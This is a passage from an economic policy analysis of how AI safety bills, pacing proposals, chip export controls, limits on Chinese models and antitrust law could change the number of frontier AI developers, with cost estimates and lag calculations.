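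Since August 2025, by contrast, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because the threshold is based on computation, these extra duties apply even to a start-up with no customers once its model crosses it. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue and order them to withdraw a model.

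### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its July version, which would have set duties that grew with the size of the developer and replaced state laws on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies,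 make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| Rule or proposal | Caps the number of developers? | Main added burden | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days of government access, voluntary | No |
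| White House Accord | No | Controls and audits, voluntary | No |
| State laws | No | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits in Illinois | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Documentation, testing, security | Yes, by ordering its withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | Evaluations and audits | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | No | Evaluations and approval | Yes, and release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No | Evaluators inside companies, liability | Yes, and it can limit the speed of progress |

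None of these would keep out a company that meets the standard, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. They could reduce the number of developers only through the cost of complying, the time it takes, or the risk of a refusal.

### What the rules cost

Nobody knows yet what the bills would cost a developer, since the regulator would write most of the requirements later. In a hypothetical but fairly generous budget, a company might employ 40 people on compliance at $1 million each and pay $20 million for outside audits, a total of $60 million a year.

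The $60 million is 6 percent of the $1 billion that GPT-5 may have cost to train. It is about 0.15 percent of what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing power and infrastructure at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about 13 minutes of that spending. But for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, $60 million is 12 percent of revenue.

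In the free-entry model, a cost of that size leaves all four firms in the market. Safety work costs more than paperwork. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core research teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If 150 people cost $1 million each, that adds $150 million, still far short of the roughly $1 billion a year it would take to drive out one of the four firms.

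This comparison leaves out delay, which could easily cost more than everything in the budget. Each of the four firms in the model earns $4 billion a year before fixed costs, or about $11 million a day, so losing all sales for five and a half days would cost a firm as much as a year of compliance. A newcomer with only one AI model would lose the full amount, while an established company could keep selling its older models.

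If a review delays every developer equally, each model still spends as long in the lead as before. A developer loses time in the lead when its rivals don't have to wait. For example, if foreign competitors exempt from the review need six months to match a model through their own research, a 30-day review shortens the developer's lead by a sixth. Competitors who rely on distillation gain nothing from the review, because they can't copy a model until customers can use it.

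A refusal is the other large risk. In the model, a 1.5 percent chance of losing a year's earnings costs a firm as much on average as the $60 million budget. Above 25 percent, expected earnings would fall below the $3 billion fixed cost and the fourth firm would not enter. Much therefore depends on how predictable the regulator is. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government the power to block models but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Drug reviewers can decide faster on applications from companies they know, and AI reviewers might do the same.

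Investors also have to commit money years before anyone knows which bill will pass or how the regulator will interpret it. If federal law is only a minimum, as all three bills now provide, a developer may also have to follow several stricter state laws. Advocates of strong safety rules have good reasons for wanting this, but complying with many sets of rules is a fixed cost, and thresholds would have to exempt small developers from it.

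### China's register

China already has a form of release approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers must find at least 90 percent of sampled answers acceptable. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Much of the assessment concerns political content, but it also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets.

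The approval process caused delays at first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, when the first approvals arrived. The regulator had registered 117 services by March 2024, 302 by the end of that year and 439 by the middle of 2025. So an approval regime can still leave many suppliers in the market.

China's experience is weaker evidence of how many companies would build frontier models under such a regime. One company can register several services, and many services run on another company's open-weight model, so the 439 services represent far fewer developers. The tests also cost little compared with a large training run, and a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. The regulator apparently did not want to keep domestic companies out, and nobody knows how many services there would have been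 without the register. The American bills are about rare catastrophes, which are harder to test for than forbidden answers, and a regulator that feared one might refuse approval much more often.

The register affected which companies could take part, though a count of approved services would not show this. The listed services come from domestic companies. ChatGPT and Claude are not listed, and their developers do not offer them in China.

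### A wait before the next model

Approval rules decide whether a model may go on sale, while pacing rules limit how fast the best models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes stopping AI development but wants Congress to slow it down. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement.

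A simple calculation shows what this would do to a company's lead. Suppose a leader needs six months to build each generation of models and its newest model makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. During a 90-day wait they have to use the older model, so in three months they do only two months' work. They need another four months to finish, and the generation takes seven months instead of six. In general, if the wait lasts w months and the new model multiplies research speed by s, the extra time for each generation is

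w × (1 − 1/s)

A follower six months behind is exempt from the rule and does its own research. It still takes six months per generation, so it gains a month on the leader with each one and catches up after six. If AI contributes more to research, the leader loses more by waiting and the follower catches up sooner.

| How much the newest model speeds up research | Leader's extra time per generation | Exempt follower catches up after |
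|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.6 months | 66 months |
| 1.5 times | 1 month | 42 months |
| 2 times | 1.5 months | 30 months |
| 3 times | 2 months | 24 months |

The leader keeps its six-month lead if the follower has to wait too, because both then take seven months per generation. It also keeps its lead if the follower improves only by distilling the leader's models. If distilling each one takes six months, the follower cannot get closer when the leader releases them more slowly.

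The effect therefore depends on which companies the rule covers. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. If "near" meant within three months, an exempt American follower would gain on the leader until it was three months behind. It would then have to wait as well, and the gap would stay at three months. A follower in China, outside the reach of American law, could keep gaining and eventually overtake the leader.

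Forecasts by Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, suggest that the effect could be large before long. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If the rule did not slow a follower at all, a six-month gap would shrink to about four months at the first milestone and to between one and two and a half months at the second. The estimates are very uncertain, and assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement.

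Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would delay each generation by five days in the example. It has also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A company that slows down alone can therefore lose much of its lead without slowing the field much.

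A rule that binds every developer might make room for another one. If the yearly fixed cost of 3 in the free-entry model covers two generations a year, stretching each generation from six to seven months lowers that cost to about 2.6. With five firms in the market, each would earn 2.8 before paying it, so a fifth could enter. This works only if developers keep the savings. Sutton's theory of competition through advance spending suggests they might spend them on larger training runs instead.

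In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed barring the laboratory with the best model from using it for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop moving by definition, and that power would be less concentrated. The frontier would probably still move, but more slowly. If the leader needed nine months per generation and its competitors needed six, a follower would close a six-month gap in two generations and then come under the ban itself. Howard does not want to slow AI research and offered the idea as a challenge to those who do.

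### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would change over time. Such an agreement between competitors raises an antitrust question, but a government could impose the limits itself.

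How these limits affect the follower depends on how long it takes to show that the safeguards work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it reaches a limit and needs four months to satisfy the evaluators. The follower is then two months from the limit when the leader moves past it. If the follower also needs four months for its own safeguards, it falls six months behind again. But if it has used its advance knowledge of the limit to prepare, or can reuse safeguards that the leader has published, it passes immediately and stays only two months behind. If the leader needs six months or more, the follower catches up at the limit, and the company that satisfies the evaluators first takes the lead. The leader can lose less of its advantage by planning its next model while it waits.

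A long stop would also let in companies that are further behind. By one estimate, the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, so reaching the level of a $1 billion model would cost about $350 million a year later. Spending more would no longer produce a visibly better model, so the escalation Sutton described would weaken and the market might hold more firms, competing mainly on price and reliability. But if safeguards turned out to be the main expense, the richest companies would have an advantage wherever the limit was set.

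OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit based on perplexity would hold back companies that rely on ever larger training runs more than those that are good at reinforcement learning.

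*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes speed limits and safety requirements of this kind from limits on inputs, such as the computing power a company may use for research. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could get around them fairly easily. Lifland prefers input limits to thresholds based on safety. A cap on research computing power would restrict the richest laboratories first and leave poorer ones alone, so it would reduce the advantage of size more directly than the other methods.

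### Do the largest developers want regulation for their own benefit?

Sacks has argued for years that licensing and release approval would leave fewer frontier AI developers. In October 2025, while serving as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

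Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton University computer scientists with no stake in the industry, made a related argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that falling training costs would make a licensing system hard to enforce, and that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies, so products everywhere would share the weaknesses of the same few models. The enforcement argument has held up well for developers behind the frontier, since open-weight models are only about four months behind on public tests and many of their developers are outside American jurisdiction. It is weaker for frontier developers, whose training runs may cost $1 billion and are hard to hide.

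If a rule costs every firm the same amount, it benefits the remaining firms only if it drives a competitor out, and a compliance cost of $60 million is far too small to do that. The capture argument therefore holds only if the rules are very expensive or include delays and refusals that hurt newcomers most.

Supporters of regulation reply that the rules spare small companies. The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require testing only for models above a threshold of computing power. This reply is convincing for the thousands of companies that build products on other companies' models, but less so for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, because it would cross a computing threshold as soon as it trained a model as large as the leaders'. A revenue threshold helps such a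 company for longer, but it also exempts a dangerous model whose developer has little revenue.

Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency or authorised private evaluators would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

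The comparison is more reassuring than the airline case, because the FAA certifies designs and does not decide how many companies may build aeroplanes. Yet Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. Certification is slow. For example, the C919, made by the Chinese manufacturer COMAC, took more than five years to get from first flight to Chinese approval. But development costs probably explain more of the concentration. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s after heavy losses on its TriStar, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Amodei also warns that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and need more aggressive measures. Rules modelled on nuclear materials would be far more likely to restrict who may build AI.

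Some of the strongest demands for regulation come from groups that gain nothing from fewer competitors. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked the Senate for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, not AI companies, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that regulation often has both moral and commercial supporters, as when Baptists and bootleggers both favoured closing liquor shops on Sundays. Large companies may therefore benefit from rules that public-interest groups support, and the details of the rules matter more than who supports them.

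Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is the best evidence of what details a leading developer would choose. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises it as too weak. Evaluators could certify themselves, and one lawyer predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of releasing the model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

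This looks like a company protecting itself from regulators rather than from competitors. Self-certified audits would be cheap for a newcomer, and investors would have less reason to fear that a model would be blocked, because blocking one would be difficult. The draft might well have left more frontier developers than the MONITOR Act would. Under Stigler's theory, an industry can use regulation to keep others out or to keep stricter rules away, but only the first reduces the number of firms. The leaked draft would be an example of the second, as would the calls that reportedly preceded the scaling back of the June executive order.

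After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that its language on state laws was "not precise enough". In December Amodei admitted that the text should not have looked like a finished bill and that its override of state laws was too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now promises to support bills that contain all five elements of the November plan, with federal law mainly as a minimum standard. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as also opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. These rules are stricter than those in the leaked draft and would burden Anthropic more. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most if its followers were exempt. If it bound all the leaders equally, it would tend to preserve their current order, in which Anthropic is at or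 near the top.

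## How do chip controls and limits on foreign models decide who can compete?

American chip controls affect Moonshot and DeepSeek, although American safety laws do not bind them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export licences to decide how much of the best AI hardware Chinese companies may buy, and in November 2026 it extended this to hardware they rent abroad. Export rules can limit the number of frontier developers without setting it, because a company can't become one without chips. Some members of Congress now also want to restrict Chinese models, which many American companies use.

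### Why chips give governments a hold

Training a frontier model takes data, technical knowledge and computing power. Data and knowledge are easy to copy, so a government can do little to keep them from a foreign company, but computing power comes from physical machines. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Akimitsu cites, call it detectable, because tens of thousands of chips in one place use as much electricity as a town; excludable, because a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others; and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and add up their speed.

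Very few companies make these chips or the machines and memory they depend on. American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can set conditions on a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for one of these inputs would hardly change the cost of the final product, because each input is a small part of that cost. The main threat is a refusal to supply, which governments control through licences.

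The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a score based on how fast they calculate. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), 790 million TPP is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so one H100 scores about 15,800. The newest BIS rule applies above 12 million TPP:

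12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. A company limited to 760 H100s might adapt someone else's model or serve a modest number of customers, but it cannot train a rival to Claude. A chip licence therefore works much like a licence to develop frontier models, with a threshold that exempts small users.

Under the proposed licences for models, a developer could pass a safety test by improving its model, but the chip rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is much harder to change. The supplier or the data centre usually has to apply for the chip licence, so the developer may not be a party to the decision.

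### From purchases to rentals

BIS first required licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for Chinese customers that met the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too much on the speed of data exchange between chips and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

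In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the system to most of the world. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a large middle group of countries from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia would each have had a chip quota. Rhodium Group puts the quota at the 50,000 H100s mentioned above for 2025 to 2027, or up to double that for a country that adopted American controls. This would have been roughly enough for one or two large training runs at a time in the whole country. Countries could have gotten around the quota by working with cloud companies that the American government had vetted, so anyone who wanted to build a frontier model there would probably have had to rent from an American company. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

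Policy on China then loosened for a time. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H800, case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), sales must not divert supply from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. Each Chinese customer can reportedly buy at most 75,000 H200s, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Like the FCC's spectrum cap, this limit stops one company from taking the whole supply. If 500,000 chips were available to China, it would take at least seven customers to buy them all.

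Meanwhile, Chinese companies could legally rent better chips than they could buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, and says that many Chinese customers had reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Even if each B200 counted as only one H100, the two deals would be about 20 and 47 times the 760-chip threshold.

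BIS closed most of this route on 19 November 2026. Under its new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Overseas data centres with such customers must also identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

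The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This puts local cloud companies at a disadvantage, along with any local AI developer that hoped to rent from them.

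### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than American ones. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

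Smuggling supplied part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Officials lose track of many chips once a dealer abroad has them.

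The controls have had less effect on models than on chips. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were no further behind than that in early 2026, so four years of tightening controls have not visibly lengthened the lag. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). But small gaps on public tests can hide larger differences, as July's test of hacking ability showed.

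The controls may have worked even though the lag has held steady, because without them Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead. A lack of money may also contribute to the lag. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. A shortage of computing power can in turn leave a company with less money for its next model, because it has to turn away paying customers. In July Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had too little computing power to serve them, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

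Developers also adapted. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes much of China's progress to models that need less computing power and to software that gets more out of weaker chips. This approach has worked well for followers but helps less in overtaking the leaders, because DeepSeek published many of its methods and American companies can use them on far more chips.

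Renting compute may have hidden the effect of the controls until now. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that renting could add more than 60 percent to the compute Chinese companies own. If they had been renting that much and lost all of it, their total compute would fall by about 38 percent. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented compute. The article relies on unnamed sources, and some data centres may still get licences.

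Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its parameters became public. The table assumes every later release also starts two months behind.

| Interval between releases | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 5 months |
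| 12 months | 14 months | 8 months |

If DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba still had chips, their releases in between would keep the lag of Chinese models as a group shorter than this. Having less computing power would probably also make each release start further behind.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business already delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them for customers overseas. Open weights would make that easier, because foreign companies can run the models on their own chips.

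### Could the controls create a second group of developers?

Critics worry that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers. As long as Nvidia can't sell freely in China, Huawei gets customers it would otherwise lose. It can spend the revenue on better chips, and eventually Chinese developers may have a supply that Washington can't cut off. The frontier would then have two national groups of developers. If their shares were equal, the concentration index by country would fall from 10,000 to 5,000.

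Huawei is selling more AI chips, and its revenue from them could reach $12 billion in 2026, up at least 60 percent, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese companies now run strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon and have begun to train some models on them.

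Low production limits Huawei's ability to compete with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips need foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

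Other American controls are partly responsible for Huawei's limited supply of chips. The United States restricts sales of chipmaking machines as well as chips, and in August 2025 BIS ended an exemption that had let a few foreign companies equip their Chinese factories without licences. The chip restrictions send customers to Huawei, but the machine restrictions keep it from making enough chips for them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, therefore rejects the argument that the controls shelter Huawei from competition. It adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips anyway. There is some evidence for this in BTW Media's *China bars ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres*, which attributes the reported ban to Chinese regulators. If Beijing keeps American chips out, American controls can't be the only reason for Huawei's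 sales.

Growing sales are weak evidence that sheltering Chinese chipmakers has worked, because any substitute sells well when buyers can't get the original. Stronger evidence would be Chinese companies training a model close to the frontier entirely on chips with Chinese memory, or buyers outside China choosing Huawei where they could also get Nvidia. The clearest test may come after February 2027. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips and their lag still does not grow, domestic supply must be better than Epoch AI's figures suggest, or smuggling must have replaced the lost chips.

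Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is still many times what one training run needs. A shortage on this scale mainly limits how many strong developers China can support and how many customers they can serve. Large companies with stockpiles or a state-backed project given the chips would suffer less than start-ups such as Moonshot. Strict controls may therefore concentrate Chinese AI development even if they don't stop it.

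### Distillation and exports of American models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer get by with fewer chips, so American officials have begun to treat it as a second way around the chip controls. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly distil American models, while saying that the administration still supported open-source models, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers, banks and cloud services. But officials would first have to show that the company had distilled a model, and it is difficult to tell from a finished model where its training data came from. A developer can also buy a model's answers through resellers, or distil an open-weight model that was itself made by distillation.

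The United States could prevent this by keeping its best models away from foreigners. In 2026, a government letter briefly required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, particularly foreigners working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone. It has since released newer Fable models. A lasting rule of this kind would protect a leading developer from imitation, but the developer would lose its foreign customers, whose payments help fund training.

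A lighter rule, such as checks on large buyers, would preserve most of that revenue. It might also make room for another leader, because in the free-entry model the market supports more leaders when followers take longer to catch up. Customers, however, would wait longer for cheap alternatives. A ban that also applied to American newcomers would remove one of their cheapest ways to get near the frontier.

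### Removing Chinese models from the American market

American chip controls may be one reason Chinese companies give their models away. A company with too few chips to serve the world's customers can still win users who run the model themselves. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, describes how China, partly constrained by the controls, has organised its AI industry around open development and rapid use.

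Many of these users are American. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that American companies, such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, choose Chinese open-weight models because they perform well, are cheap and are easy to customise. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

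*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that export controls limit the hardware China can use but not the models it can distribute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that nobody can recall weights once a laboratory has published them. A ban on using a model can still work for government contractors, because the government can write conditions into their contracts and check that they are met. A ban would be much harder to enforce against a small company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

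The effect on competition depends on what would replace the Chinese models. In early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was nearly three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. Removing all the Chinese models would therefore have roughly doubled the best open-weight model's lag, from three months to six. Companies that sell access to open models, such as Fireworks, would have had a weaker product, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had more room to raise prices. Before Amazon released Ergo, removing the Chinese models would probably have increased the lag by more.

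Start-ups that adapt open models might lose more than ordinary customers would. Adapting a strong model takes far fewer chips than training one from nothing, and a company can learn from this before it tries to build its own. Without Chinese models, these start-ups would have to begin with an older American model. American developers of open models would face less competition and might invest more. If Amazon or another company closed the three-month gap, most of the loss would disappear and the security benefit would come with few drawbacks, so the chairs' second recommendation matters for their first.

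The proposal is much narrower than a complete removal of Chinese models, since Airbnb could keep using them unless it took on federal work. But large contractors often prefer a single set of tools and may require their suppliers to use the same ones. A federal list of barred models could spread into private contracts this way, as the names of the big three rating agencies did.

### Power, permits and public computing

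Governments also influence who gets computing power at home, though they mostly don't choose which developers get it. The world's AI chips amounted to about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, a newcomer that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 70 megawatts. Akimitsu notes that the grid can't connect new supply quickly. A new data centre may wait years for a connection, so a company that applied early has an advantage that later applicants can't immediately overcome with money alone.

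A developer can avoid the wait by building its own power supply, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024 when it brought in gas turbines for its first large data centre. The turbines led to a local dispute over air pollution and permits. A developer can also rent computing power from cloud providers, which supply almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several of them also train models themselves or have invested in a developer.

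Grid connections resemble radio spectrum more than chips do, because utilities and public authorities already decide who gets them and in what order. A government that gave some data centres faster permits or earlier connections could, for example, ask them to lease a tenth of their capacity to smaller developers in return. For a one-gigawatt data centre, that would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The condition would cost the owner little if the tenants paid the market price. It would help newcomers that lacked access to chips, but only if they could pay.

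Public computing programmes serve developers who can't pay for their own computing power, but they have been small. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported wider access. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, while ByteDance's arrangement in Malaysia covered nearly seven times as many. A programme of Isambard-AI's size lets universities study AI models and train moderately sized ones, but it is too small for any developer to compete at the frontier.

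A rich country could afford a larger facility. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost very roughly $2.5 billion to install, about what Anthropic spends on computing power and infrastructure in three weeks. But if a hundred research groups shared them equally, each would get only 1,000, far too few to train a frontier model. To help a new developer reach the frontier, the government would have to give most of the facility to one applicant for months at a time and keep buying newer chips as the leaders' spending grew.

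## Can antitrust law change the number of frontier developers?

Antitrust law, or competition law, restricts what companies may do to one another, whereas licences and chip controls restrict who may build a frontier model. It already covers every developer that sells in the United States. In principle it could keep the number of frontier developers up by stopping large companies from absorbing small ones. American and European authorities have looked at most of the deals in which this happened and have blocked none. Since September 2026 the law has also been an obstacle to an agreement among the leading developers to slow down.

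### What authorities and courts can do

Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A court that finds a violation can break the company up or make it share something its rivals need. In September 2025, a judge who had found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly ordered it to share some search data with competitors but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

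Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2024 an appeals court upheld a ruling that American Airlines and JetBlue's alliance in the north-east violated section 1, even though the airlines had not merged, according to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*.

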